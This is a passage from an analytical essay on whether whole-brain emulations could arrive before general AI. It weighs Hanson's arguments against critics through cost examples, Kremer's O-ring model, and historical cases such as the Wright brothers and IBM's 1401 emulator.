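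Rights would matter much more to the first investors, who hope to profit before wages fall. A developer who owns the emulated accountant can keep the $40 an hour difference between the human wage and the hardware cost. If the accountant is legally free, it can keep most of the $40 until competition from other copies lowers its price, and after that the employer benefits. Employers would want the accountant in either case, but the developer may earn very little if it is free.

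Hanson proposes to solve this with debt, like the loans that paid for copies of the contract lawyer in his 1994 essay. He thinks debt would be good enough for most jobs, because slavery hurts motivation. But he also wrote in 1994 that investors might need to refuse credit to any em whose fellow copy had defaulted on purpose, or lend to a whole family of copies at once, and that the law would have to allow these arrangements.

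A world where ems had no rights could also be a problem for investors. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that because the first scans would be destructive, volunteers would have to expect decent treatment afterwards, unless somebody killed them against their will. He expects the first volunteers to be high earners at the peak of their careers, and such people have a lot to lose by becoming somebody's property. The developer needs ems to have enough legal protection to reassure volunteers, but not so much that an em can keep all the profits.

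### Ems under hostile laws

Hanson also answers legal objections more generally, arguing that cheap ems would appear under almost any law. In 1994 he argued that unless countries acted together, a ban would only delay uploads until some other country developed them. Even a world government might miss people who copied uploads covertly and hid them with cryptography. He later told io9 that high minimum wages would tempt business people to run hidden copies of themselves, and that stopping them might take draconian enforcement.

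In his post on em wages, Hanson gave the example of an em that costs $10 a year to create when the market wage is $100 a year. Many people would want to run one secretly, and to catch them, inspectors might have to keep checking every object that could contain a computer. Hanson concluded that letting wages fall would be safer because it would remove most of the temptation.

The example is persuasive about small-time piracy. Somebody could run a stolen em on a computer in the basement and have it do a lot of bookkeeping. But somebody else must already have built the em, and that project would be much harder to hide. It would need microscopes, a large staff, volunteers whose brains it would destroy, and perhaps a billion dollars.

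Large firms and their financiers would struggle to operate in secret even after the research was finished. Auditors would ask who had done the work. A bank could not go to court to seize an illegal em when a borrower defaulted, and a patent on a banned product would bring in little money. Any employee with a grudge, or any em with access to email, could report the firm. A black market might therefore make ems common while earning nothing for the investors who paid to develop them.

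Moving abroad is more realistic. In a country that welcomed ems, a firm could borrow openly, sign contracts and sell legal or engineering services over the internet. It would still need foreign customers and investors whose governments allowed them to take part. Hanson told io9 that the few places with em-friendly rules would soon dominate the world. His prediction depends on the extraordinary growth rates that Caplan disputes, but investors would need only one stable country with a decent-sized market.

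Until such a country appeared, the law could make the early bets less attractive. If investors thought there was a 40% chance that governments would shut them out, the value of the 1% attempt in the earlier example would fall from $1.5 billion to about $900 million, and they would turn down the billion-dollar project. Hanson conceded to Caplan that regulatory and other delays would make the em economy start later than it could. That concession is important to the ordering claim because every year of delay gives general AI another year to arrive first.

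### Evolution's legacy code

*Lena*, the story that Belkin discusses, is set after the original Miguel Acevedo dies in 2073. Uploads in the story drive vehicles, write reports and translate, and their operators force them to comply. Belkin infers that uploads in that world must be more capable than other AI, or cheaper to run. In the real world, engineered AI did many of these tasks first.

Belkin argues that evolution shaped the human brain for survival, so a simulated brain carries "legacy code" that has nothing to do with modern work. People are uniquely flexible, he says, but poor at calculation. He thinks using simulated brains to fly drones or write software makes no more sense than using human brains for long division.

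But employers paid people to do long division until machines could do it more cheaply. A brain that is badly suited to a task can still be the best option until someone engineers a substitute.

Hanson takes more seriously the idea that the legacy is an asset. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, on Overcoming Bias, he agrees that brains are wasteful for simple sequential calculations, because a person uses a whole brain for each step, but he disagrees about broader work. A programmer can add a function by writing new code, but evolution had little spare brain tissue to work with. To add an ability, it had to grow more tissue, delete something old or organise existing tissue more efficiently. Hanson thinks that, over a very long time, this produced code that is hard to take apart but unusually well integrated.

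Artificial code, by contrast, comes in modules that people can easily change. It also "rots" because each round of changes makes the next one harder, until programmers give up and rewrite the system. Hanson therefore expects artificial code to take narrow jobs that change quickly, while brain code keeps stable jobs that involve many other tasks. In a company, ems might make the broad decisions while other software handled the details.

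He proposes a test using existing data. If he is right, code written by other code should be even less well organised than code written by people and rot faster. A commenter agreed that this happens when software generates programs from database designs. Programmers usually regenerate these programs after a change instead of editing them. But this is a fairly easy case for his claim, because the generator follows fixed rules and has no general understanding of the task.

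People who expect brain-like software to lose say that other software could have better memory, fewer biases or a design that is easier to understand. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson says he thinks these complaints apply just as much to familiar software. In informal Twitter polls in August 2017, only about a quarter of respondents expected human-like software to lose badly to the kinds of software people already wrote. Most of the pessimism came from people who expected entirely new kinds to appear.

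Hanson treated this as a vague faith in change. Belkin has the stronger argument here, because a new kind of AI did appear. He describes the AI of 2026 as something developers grew from large amounts of data and computation instead of designing piece by piece. Hanson's essay on brain code mentions statistical learning only as the source of a few parts of artificial code. His contrast between tangled brains and tidy modules fits hand-written programs much better than large trained networks, which are also hard to divide into independent parts.

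Hanson credited human minds with fitting existing institutions such as language, firms and law. Trained systems may also have this advantage, because a system trained on what people write learns to work with many of the same conventions. Belkin says nobody needs to simulate a human to distil what humans do. That doesn't rule out Hanson's idea that brain-like software would keep some senior or tangled jobs, but it makes it harder to assume there would be many of them.

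A commenter on Hanson's wage post described another rival, partway between an em and ordinary AI. Engineers would work out how some parts of the brain operate and put those parts into useful products one at a time. Eventually the improved parts might do all economically important work before anyone uploaded a whole person. The commenter accepts that brain-like abilities are valuable but doubts that buyers would need the whole brain to get them.

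### Hiring a first-rate engineer without general AI

These objections look quite different in a world where general AI does not exist and is not expected soon.

| Objection | Does it depend on a rival? | What remains without general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Funders want superhuman machines (Tyler) | Partly | Employers still have human-sized jobs to fill |
| People have unwanted traits (Stross) | Mostly | Human applicants have the same traits |
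| An em would claim rights (Bahner) | No | Employers pay more, and developers may keep less |
| Brains carry legacy code (Belkin) | Yes | Nothing else can do the whole job |

A first-rate engineer might cost an employer $150 an hour, while an em of her might cost $30 an hour to run at human speed. If the em works eight hours a day and the firm runs her for the other sixteen so that she can sleep and enjoy herself, the hardware costs $90 per hour of work. If the law also entitles her to $20 in spending money for each hour she works, and supervision and software add another $10, the total is $120. The firm would then save $30 an hour despite her rights and her need for sleep. At 2,000 hours of work a year each, 10,000 copies would save their employers $600 million a year.

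The saving would disappear if the hardware cost more than $40 an hour. A firm could pay up to $120 an hour if it used only fresh copies that never needed rest, but those copies would lack experience from the job. An engineer who remembers why last month's design failed is worth more than a rested copy without that memory. When a commenter at Econlib suggested switching on an emulated chef for one recipe and then switching it off, Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

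Stricter laws would shrink the market but might not close it. If the em had to receive the full $150 and pay for her own hardware, as a human pays for food and rent, the employer would save nothing per hour. It might still hire her if equally good human engineers were unavailable. It might also value her speed, since at ten times human speed she could do a year of design work in a little over five weeks. If the employer had to pay both the $150 wage and the $90 hardware bill, she would cost $240 an hour, and only an urgent or unusually difficult project would justify hiring her.

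Tyler's complaint about finding the em a body is much more serious for surgeons, because the crude artificial fingers that would do for Hanson's em novelists would not be enough for heart surgery. Each copy would also need an operating theatre, nurses and a patient, so 10,000 emulated surgeons could not start work as easily as 10,000 engineers in virtual offices.

A hospital could not employ ems on the black market either. It would need licences and insurance, and regulators would have to decide what to do with thousands of identical surgeons after one of them made a terrible mistake. Hanson's 1994 essay suggests holding all copies responsible for what any one of them does and letting them insure against it. Some hospitals would still want to hire ems. A town with an operating theatre but no surgeon might pay one the full human wage. It might also want the em to have some of the motives that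 Stross would leave out of his car, since a surgeon should object when told to remove the wrong kidney.

Software that could do the engineer's whole job for $5 an hour would undercut her, just as the $1 software undercut the emulated accountant. The result is less clear if the software can do only the routine calculations. If it took over 1,500 of the engineer's 2,000 hours, the firms that wanted 10,000 copies of her would need only 2,500 for the same projects, but they might start more projects because engineering would be cheaper.

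## Would a partial or faulty emulation find buyers?

The emulated engineer and surgeon worked as well as the people whose brains were scanned, but the first emulations would almost certainly be worse. A developer might leave out regions it couldn't model, or run a whole-brain emulation that forgot everything after ten minutes. The conditional claim covers emulations that are *nearly* available, so it depends on what a buyer would pay for a partial or faulty one.

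If an emulation's value rises steadily with its fidelity, a developer can sell a poor one and use the income to build a better one. But if an emulation is worth almost nothing until nearly everything works, investors have to pay for all the research before the first sale.

Tyler expects no income from whole-brain emulation during its development. He calls it "a technology which doesn't work" and concludes that it has no applications and is unlikely to attract funding. That description fit emulated workers when he wrote it, but it fits any technology before its first working version. His argument counts against nearly finished emulations only if they stay useless until they are complete.

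The opposite view rests on the brain's tolerance for disturbance. A fever warms every neuron and alcohol changes the chemistry of the whole brain, yet people with a mild fever or after a few drinks can still talk, remember where they work and answer an email. If small errors in a brain model act like small changes in temperature or chemistry, an early emulation might perform like someone feverish and slightly drunk, which would still be impressive and perhaps useful.

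The price of a faulty emulation would depend on how easily someone could check its work. Suppose an emulated accountant costs $20 an hour, and a human accountant who costs $60 an hour checks everything it does. If checking an hour's work takes 20 minutes, the total is $40 and the firm saves $20. If checking takes 40 minutes, the firm saves nothing. A firm can quickly check whether a set of accounts balances, but it may have to repeat an audit to find out whether a faulty emulation missed a fraud.

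The comparison with drunkenness may also understate how impaired a faulty emulation would be. Alcohol temporarily disturbs a brain that has all its mechanisms, while an emulation could lack a mechanism and would not recover with time.

### When 99% of a brain is not nearly enough

In *How Good 99% Brains?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives a reason to expect little from an incomplete brain. Programmers can measure a part of a software system by its lines of code, which roughly track how much understanding went into it, or by the processors, memory and communication it uses. The two measures can differ enormously. A weather program might spend nearly all its computing time repeating a few hundred lines of arithmetic, while thousands of other lines read data, handle errors and draw maps. Deleting the lines that use the least computing time, to save 1% of the total, would break the program.

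Hanson thinks the volume of a brain region measures the resources it uses, not the amount of code it contains. As evidence, he notes that activity seems roughly even across the brain. The easiest quarter of the brain to understand might therefore hold 1% or less of the code, and a team that understood 99% of the volume could still be very far from making anything as useful as a person. Medical cases offer some support for this view, since a small injury in the upper brainstem can cause a coma, while surgeons can remove much larger pieces of tissue elsewhere and leave the patient able to think and speak.

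Hanson, writing about AI, concluded that engineers who understood most of the brain would still struggle to write human-level software, which left time for ems to arrive first. An emulator doesn't need to understand each part, and a complete scan captures the small, dense regions along with the large, repetitive ones. But the argument counts against a partial emulation, whose builders have to choose what to leave out, and against a faulty one if its builders have the wrong equations for a rare cell type that a small but vital region depends on.

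An economic model shows how quickly such losses can add up. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, describes products that one bad part can ruin. The title refers to the seals whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In the model, a firm has to complete n tasks, and q is the average share of the product's full value that survives a worker's performance of a task. Expected output is

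E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is capital, α determines how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task is done perfectly. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins one product in 20, or one who always reduces the product's value by 5%. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that two mediocre workers cannot replace a good one.

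To apply this to an emulation, treat each part of the brain as a task and ignore capital:

value = value of a perfect emulation × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

An emulation with 100 parts, each at 99% quality, has 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the value of a perfect one. If a perfect emulated accountant is worth $60 an hour, this one is worth about $22. With 1,000 such parts, it is worth about a quarter of a cent an hour.

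| Quality of each part | 10 parts | 100 parts | 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Nobody knows how many parts a brain has in this sense. If it has about 1,000, raising the quality of each from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the emulation's value more than 8,000 times. A project could improve for years with nothing to sell, and then its product could become valuable in a single round of work. This would fit Tyler's prediction of no early income and the late rush of money in Hanson's scenario.

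Kremer wrote about workers in firms, so applying his formula to the abilities of a single mind is a stretch, though perhaps a reasonable one. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, an episode of their economics podcast, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin think the logic fits individuals better than whole economies. Benzell's example is someone who is smart and strong but a bad worker because they are lazy. Firms can more easily reorganise around a weak link.

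A faulty emulation (em) might find buyers. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can concentrate on the rest, whose value rises. An em that could reconcile ledgers but not give tax advice might therefore sell as an assistant to a human accountant.

But even in this model, adoption comes in jumps, and a firm may need to automate several tasks together before automating any of them is profitable. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also finds uneven gains when firms give machines unbroken runs of steps. An em that failed at every fourth step would repeatedly need a human to take over, even though it did three-quarters of the work well. Both papers are theoretical and concern AI, but anyone selling a partial emulation would face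 the same problem.

### Spare parts and shared mistakes

The calculation changes a great deal if the brain has spare parts. People often regain speech or movement after a stroke, and some children who have half of the brain surgically removed still learn to talk and read. Suppose each of the 1,000 parts has a spare, either one can do the job alone, and each fails completely 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail only 0.01% of the time, and the emulation keeps about 90% of its value instead of 0.004%.

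An emulator's mistakes may not be independent. A stroke leaves normal cells outside the damaged area, but a wrong equation for one type of neuron affects every neuron of that type, including those that could otherwise compensate. Patients also recover partly by relearning what they have lost, which a model with fixed synapses couldn't do.

Recovery from brain injury is therefore good evidence that an em could survive scattered scanning errors, such as a damaged slice or some misread synapses, but much weaker evidence that it could survive a mistake in the rules its neurons follow. But a developer who finds such a mistake can correct every affected neuron at once, which is another reason to expect a long period of useless models followed by rapid improvement.

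### Which jobs could a faulty em do?

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) rates models partly by whether they can go on learning for seconds, days or years, or not at all. It also rates plasticity, the ability of connections to change, on a scale from a completely static network to one that grows and removes its own connections.

A developer's easiest option would be to keep every synapse as it was in the scan. Researchers have had good equations for the electrical signals in neurons since the 1950s, and those signals take milliseconds. Learning changes synapses over minutes and hours and builds new ones over days and weeks, through chemistry that scientists understand much less well.

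An em with fixed synapses might follow a conversation for a few minutes, using the activity already passing through its network, and then lose track of it. It would resemble Henry Molaison, who could still talk sensibly after brain surgery in 1953 but could form almost no new conscious memories. Unlike the em, Molaison could still learn new physical skills with practice.

A frozen em would still have the skills its original had on the day of the scan. Its owner could start a fresh copy for every job and give it written notes. If each copy worked for ten minutes and spent four of them reading the notes, hardware costing $20 an hour would cost about $33 per hour of useful work, well below the human accountant's $60. The em might translate a page, give an opinion on an X-ray or answer an engineering question about a beam, but it couldn't spend a year redesigning a bridge.

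An em with the wrong learning rules could be harder to detect. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, can impair the formation of new memories, and antidepressants can change how people respond emotionally. Small chemical errors in a model might have similar effects. An emulated lawyer could start work careful and good-humoured, and two months later be reckless, anxious or unable to remember a client's name. The emulation might even drift into a state that no living brain can reach.

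The owner could restart the lawyer from a saved copy every morning, but that copy would know nothing about yesterday's case. Testing at human speed would also be slow, since a fault that appears only after six months would take six months to find. A good match with brain recordings would not be enough to reassure a buyer. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that such recordings often don't determine a model's parameters. Two models could therefore match the same data but behave differently in a new situation.

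| Fault | Work the em might still do | Work it probably couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed synapses | Short, separate judgements | Long projects, or jobs that require training |
| Wrong learning rules | A day's work from a saved copy | Research or management lasting months |
| Unstable mood | Drafts that someone else checks | Negotiation or emergency medicine |
| Missing personal memories | General technical work | Work that depends on old clients and colleagues |
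| Poor control of a body | Writing or mathematics | Surgery |

The order of tasks also matters. In a version of Kremer's model where workers perform tasks in sequence, the best workers take the later stages, because a mistake there destroys something more valuable. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. Employers might likewise use faulty ems for first drafts and pay humans to finish the work.

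Even then, the discount could be steep. In Kremer's main model, firms group workers of equal skill together, and wages vary with worker quality q raised to the power n/(1 − α). With ten tasks and an α of one third, the power is 15, so workers of 95% quality earn 46% as much as perfect ones. At that discount, making the emulated accountant 5% worse lowers its break-even cost from $60 to about $28 an hour.

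Faults matter less when an employer can make many attempts and keep the best one. If each copy of an unstable mathematician had an independent 5% chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one of 100 copies found it would be 99.4%. In this sort of work, quantity can replace quality, contrary to Kremer's assumption. But copies of one person would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower. The firm would also be running 100 disturbed minds, which many customers would find horrifying and a government might well ban.

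### Does an emulation need the molecules?

The physicist Richard Jones thinks a model without molecular detail would be too faulty to count as an upload. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, he compares a brain with the processor in a phone. Engineers can simulate the processor without tracking its atoms because its designers gave every circuit element a clear threshold, so small atomic differences between two chips don't change their digital outputs.

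Jones says evolution gave the brain no such clean digital layer. Signals in the brain keep changing its physical structure, through proteins that change shape to open channels, release chemicals and strengthen synapses. He cites the biologist Dennis Bray, who pointed out in 1995 that a single protein can act as a logic gate, with other chemicals as its inputs and outputs. Circuits of these proteins let an amoeba swim towards food without neurons. Neurons added fast electrical signals to this older machinery, so Jones concludes that a true simulation would have to work at the molecular scale. He doesn't expect any foreseeable computer to manage this.

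In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson objects that the same argument would apply to lungs, muscles and bones. Engineers have built working replacements for several organs without modelling every molecule. He says evolution does use modular designs, and that programmable chips called FPGAs can also change their own connections in response to the information they process. He adds that most people who think ems are possible expect a scan to record a lot of chemistry as well as structure.

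His main argument is that any signal processor must protect its signals from most of the other physical activity inside it to turn inputs into outputs reliably. Only a small fraction of its physical properties can therefore affect the signals much. Someone who identifies those properties, and how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, can copy the processor's function and ignore the rest.

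Hanson's evidence is the cochlear implant, which works without a molecular model of the damaged inner-ear cells it bypasses. A microphone picks up sound, a small computer converts it into electrical pulses, and electrodes deliver these to the auditory nerve. By Hanson's count, which is now dated, 200,000 people had the implant.

This is good evidence that engineers can replace a part that carries fast signals, but much weaker evidence that they can reproduce learning, because the patient's own brain has to learn to interpret the implant's crude signals, often over months. The comparison with FPGAs has a similar weakness. It shows that hardware can rewire itself, but a developer would still need to know the rules a brain follows when it rewires. Hanson could therefore be right about an em's first few minutes while Jones is right about the following months.

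Jones also sets a higher standard than most employers would. He wants a simulation whose outputs nobody could distinguish from the original brain's, and that would convince an observer it had captured the person's identity. A firm hiring an accountant doesn't need that, but it usually does need someone who can learn, and his case for molecular detail is strongest for learning.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which details a faithful model needs. If Jones is right, a company could discover this in a fly long before it spent billions on emulating a person.

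### Customers who don't want a worker

The cochlear implant also shows that people will pay for an imperfect replacement for one part of the nervous system, but nearly everything else in its customers' brains works. In the O-ring formula, one artificial part at 70% quality among 999 natural parts at close to 100% leaves about 70% of the full value, while an em made entirely of parts at 70% would be worthless. The implant's customers would otherwise hear very little, whereas an em accountant has to compete with human accountants.

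Other buyers might want a model of the brain for research. Zanichelli and colleagues mention basic science, faster testing of treatments and a possible route to AI with human-like values as motives for pursuing emulation, but they don't mention hiring ems.

Neuroscientists can use even a bad model. When its activity or behaviour differs from the animal's, they can use the difference to decide what to measure next. For these customers, a model's value rises fairly steadily with its fidelity. But they mostly pay with research grants and publish what they learn, so a developer would struggle to make a large profit from them.

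Drug companies have more to spend, and a crude model could still help them. Suppose a company plans 20 trials costing $50 million each, and 18 will fail. A virtual brain that identified three of the failures in advance would save $150 million. But if it also led the company to reject one good drug worth $1 billion, the company would lose more than it saved.

However, a drug company would need a model to include different details than an employer would. Psychiatric drugs generally act on receptors and other proteins, so a model without them would be of little use. Electron microscopy, the usual way to map synapses, records very little of this chemistry. But a virtual patient doesn't have to remember law school or be any particular person. Sales to drug companies would therefore help pay for better chemistry in brain models, but would do little to fund capturing one lawyer's memories and skills.

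Hospitals might also buy a replacement for one damaged brain region, even if no one had modelled the regions around it. Each customer would pay for part of the work, but combining the parts into a whole person would still need separate investors.

### Brain parts for AI developers

AI developers could be richer customers than hospitals, and their demand might hurt emulation. As the commenter on Hanson's wage post suggested, useful brain parts could reach the market long before a whole em. If someone discovered the rule by which the brain forms a lasting memory from a single experience, an AI developer could put it into existing software at once, while an emulation team would still have to model the rest of the brain.

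The developer would also have engineers, computers and paying customers ready. It wouldn't need the rule to work exactly as it does in a human, as long as the product improved. At least one company, Flourish, seems to be pursuing this deliberately. It has reportedly raised $500 million, and it employs neuroscientists and wants brain data to help find what one of them calls the brain's "core algorithm".

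Emulation teams might move towards AI without meaning to. When they lack data on how part of the brain works, they can train a neural network to fill the gap. The network may do the job well even if it works differently from the part it replaced. Each substitution makes the product more capable but less faithful to the original brain. Employers would encourage this, since those able to edit an em would have reasons to remove its distractions, connect it directly to other software and perhaps strip out whatever gives it a claim to rights. After enough editing, they would own an AI with some brain-like parts.

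How much this would speed up AI is uncertain. Neuroscience has probably contributed only modestly to AI progress so far, though that could be because neuroscientists have not yet worked out the brain's most useful mechanisms. Some emulation research would also do little for AI developers. A map of one person's synapses doesn't by itself explain how the brain learns, so better scanning could help emulation more than AI.

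Hanson accepts in *How Good 99% Brains?* that researchers close to emulating a whole brain would have better data for understanding its parts. He doubts this would let AI overtake emulations, because a brain may have too many parts for anyone to understand them all in time. A reader replied that developers don't need to understand every part, since they can give a simple learning system a lot of data and let it learn the rest. If the reader is right, one good learning rule from the brain could be worth far more to an AI developer than Hanson's argument implies.

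This makes it harder for early sales to bring ems before general AI. If brain parts are useless in isolation, as Hanson's argument suggests, emulation companies won't have much to sell, though AI developers won't gain much from the parts either. If the parts are valuable on their own, emulation companies can earn money early, but AI developers will be among their best customers. Medical products partly avoid this problem, because something like a better cochlear implant does little for an AI developer. Its maker could fund some brain modelling without helping the main competitor to ems.

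## What past technologies suggest

Whether flawed early products can lead to a finished technology is partly a historical question, and both sides cite past technologies. Sceptics point to aeroplanes, which engineers built without copying birds. Supporters point to old computer programs, which firms moved to new machines without rewriting them. These examples bear on different claims. The ordering claim looks unlikely if engineers usually find a substitute for an animal's ability long before anyone can copy the animal. The prices customers paid for the first clumsy steam engines are better evidence about the conditional claim.

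### What the Wright brothers left out

Tyler says engineers learned from nature that flight was possible, but did not get the details they used from it. He thinks the same is true in many other fields. Nobody scanned a kidney to make a water filter or a beaver's dam to build the Hoover Dam. Solar panels look little like leaves, and submarines look little like fish. He concludes that it would be very strange if machine intelligence turned out much like human intelligence. He accepts taking clues from the brain, but objects to the idea that someone will scan a brain and start it up in a computer before other routes work.

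Early aviators took clues from birds. *The aircraft that may fly like a flock of geese* (2025) traces this practice from Leonardo da Vinci, who sketched how birds balance and soar, to Otto Lilienthal, Igo Etrich and the Wright brothers. Lilienthal studied storks and built gliders with curved wings, which give more lift than flat ones. The Wrights watched soaring birds twist their wing tips to keep balance, and built a wing that the pilot could twist with cables.

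The Wrights kept a few principles of bird flight and ignored the rest, including flapping. A bird's wing has to produce lift and thrust together, which takes light bones, strong muscles and precise control of the wing's shape throughout each beat. A fixed wing only has to produce lift, while a propeller produces the thrust, so engineers can improve one without redesigning the other. A propeller also suits an engine that already turns a shaft.

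An AI developer could treat the brain in the same way, borrowing a learning rule and ignoring the rest. But the Wrights had the narrow goal of building a machine that would stay up and go where the pilot steered it. A swallow can also catch insects, land on a wire and heal a damaged wing, and more than a century later nobody can build one. Flight is therefore a good guide to what AI developers will do if employers want one narrow ability at a time, but a worse one if they want the full range of a good employee's abilities.

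Research group AI Impacts (2020) has made a more systematic comparison of evolved and engineered flight. It took two animals and ten machines and estimated how far each could travel on a given amount of energy, then made a second comparison that also gave credit for the weight moved. These are the middle estimates for some of them:

| Flyer | Weight × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
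|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm (model aeroplane) | 0.12 | 32 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

An earlier version of AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* found natural designs ahead by less than tenfold when weight counted and about a thousandfold when it did not. The study's editor announced the original result in a blog post, *flights of wonder*, with the words "Evolution mostly won." In October 2022 the group added the Zephyr aircraft, which is about fifty times as efficient as the albatross on the measure that includes weight. The butterfly still leads by a factor of about 200 when only distance counts.

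The Wright Flyer is more relevant to the ordering claim than either winner. It was about fifty times less efficient than an albatross, but an albatross can't carry a person. An engineered substitute can therefore succeed commercially while it is still far less efficient than its natural counterpart. General AI might likewise do accounting work before simulated minds do, even if it uses much more energy than a brain.

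Engineers also kept learning from birds after they had built aeroplanes. *Bio-Inspired Drag Reduction, Power Management, and Energy Harvesting* (2025) reviews features that aircraft designers might still adopt, such as the tiny drag-reducing ridges on feathers. Brain research could similarly help AI developers for decades without anyone emulating a brain.

### Horses, pigeons and insulin

Supporters of emulation counter that people rode horses and sent messages by pigeon for thousands of years before anyone could build a car or a telegraph. These people had little idea how a horse's muscles work or how a pigeon finds its way home. They added a saddle or a message tube to an animal that evolution had already produced. Emulation might use a brain in much the same way, if the scan captured most of the design and engineers had to add only a computer and some models of cells.

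Early engine makers had to compete with these harnessed animals. In 1702 the inventor Thomas Savery told mine owners that an engine doing the work of two horses would replace ten or twelve, since horses need rest and the owner has to keep spares (quoted in Ptak 2011, *the incredible and useless dog engines of 1895 and 1939 continued*). Savery was using a break-even cost, and he was right to count the animals' idle hours. A seller of ems would make a similar case to an employer who pays for holidays and sick leave.

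But horses reproduce, so a farmer could get more of them without building them or knowing any biology. The closest equivalent for brains is hiring people, which employers already do. An em would be more like a mechanical horse built from a scan of a real one, and no such machine appeared between the horse and the car. The example explains why people use natural abilities before they can engineer them, but it gives little reason to expect an artificial copy to come next.

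Insulin is a better example for the supporters. From the 1920s, people with diabetes injected insulin from pigs and cattle, and in 1982 Eli Lilly began selling human insulin that bacteria had made from copied human genetic instructions. The company made an exact copy of the human molecule because it had to work in human bodies, and bacteria already had the machinery to make proteins. Tyler's list has no similar case. Ems would also have to fit into existing offices, laws and professions designed for people. But brains have no cheap, ready-made means of copying like the one bacteria provided for insulin.

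### Moving old programs to a new machine

Hanson compares emulation to moving an old program to a new computer, which IBM did on a large scale in the 1960s. According to IBM's own history, before the System/360 of 1964, customers who bought a new computer had to scrap their programs and start again. Many of IBM's customers used the 1401, a small business machine, and had already paid for a lot of software. Honeywell, a competitor, offered them a product called Liberator to help move their programs to a Honeywell computer.

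In January 1964 John Haanstra, an IBM division president, proposed selling an improved 1401 in place of the smaller System/360 models. The improved 1401 would run six times as fast as the old one for the same price. Fred Brooks, who managed the System/360 project, thought this would kill the System/360, because the 1401's market accounted for more than half of the machines in the System/360 sales forecast. Brooks recounts this in *Mod 30 Emulation of 1401* (Brooks and Garner, 2012), a collection of emails.

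Brooks and two of his engineers flew to the laboratory in Endicott, New York, that night and joined the chief architect of the Model 30, one of the smaller System/360 machines. By dawn the architect and the two engineers had designed the core of a 1401 emulator. They calculated that, with one very minor change to the Model 30, it would run 1401 programs at least four times as fast as a real 1401. Others still had to test the emulator and extend it to every operation, but the design and the speed estimate were enough for Brooks to win the argument in the following days.

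The engineers could work so quickly because the Model 30 used microcode. A processor carries out an instruction such as "add these numbers" as a series of smaller steps. Microcode stores those steps as a kind of program instead of building them into complicated circuits, an idea Maurice Wilkes suggested in 1951. *Simulating the IBM 360/50 mainframe from its microcode* (2022) explains that this lets one processor support different sets of instructions. The Model 30 could carry out the 1401's instructions once it had microcode for them.

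The emulator also had to do some translation. McCormack, Schansman and Womack explain in *1401 Compatibility Feature on the IBM System/360 Model 30* that the 1401 numbered its storage locations in decimal and the Model 30 in binary, so the emulator looked up each address in a conversion table. The two machines also used different codes for letters and digits. These conversions made old programs run more slowly than new ones written for the Model 30, though nearly always faster than on the 1401. The IBM engineers had considered translating the programs or simulating the 1401 in ordinary software, but rejected these methods as too slow or too dependent on manual work.

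McCormack and his colleagues call the emulator "never a solution in itself". They expected customers to use it while writing new programs and to let some of the old ones fall out of use. Some customers took a long time to do this. IBM still offered 1401 emulation on two of its machines in 1982, according to later emails between Garner and Altmark.

The emulator also didn't protect all of IBM's business. In a history that Garner quotes to Brooks, Charles Branscomb thinks the System/360 would have struggled without good emulators, but that IBM should probably have sold the improved 1401 too. IBM's share of the market for computers renting at $2,500 to $10,000 a month fell from 87% in 1964 to 47% in 1969, so many customers evidently cared about more than keeping their old programs.

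### A copy made 35 years late

The 6502 is a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II and other early home computers. *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* describes how Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman copied it long after its paper designs had disappeared. They stripped the casing from old chips with sulphuric acid, photographed the chips through a microscope and traced the images on a computer. From the tracings, they worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. They fed the list of connections into a simple simulator that could have run almost any circuit of the same type.

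This is a small-scale analogue of whole-brain emulation, with the same steps of scanning, translating and running. James, Silverman and Silverman say in *Visualizing a classic CPU in action*, a summary for a graphics conference, that their model was correct as soon as they had finished tracing the chip. But the chip had very few kinds of part, and engineers already knew how those parts behaved.

According to the team's website, Visual6502, preserving the chip took six weeks of one person's spare time, plus many months of programming for a simulator that the team reused on another chip. The project had no commercial purpose. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) say in their conference slides that they wanted to preserve and understand historic computers. People who only wanted to play old games already had emulators that reproduced the processor's instructions without simulating its transistors.

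Copying an old machine makes commercial sense when

cost of the copier + extra cost of running the copy < cost of rewriting

Suppose 1,000 firms each have programs for an old computer that would cost $50,000 to rewrite. An emulator costs $1 million to develop, and because it runs slowly, each firm spends another $10,000 on computing time. Emulation then costs $11 million in total, compared with $50 million for rewriting. If only one firm needs the programs, emulation costs $1.01 million, so the firm should rewrite them for $50,000. IBM had thousands of customers with expensive programs, and the core of its emulator took one night to design. The 6502 team's method of copying the chip was fairly simple, but cheaper emulators already ran anything that people would have paid to run.

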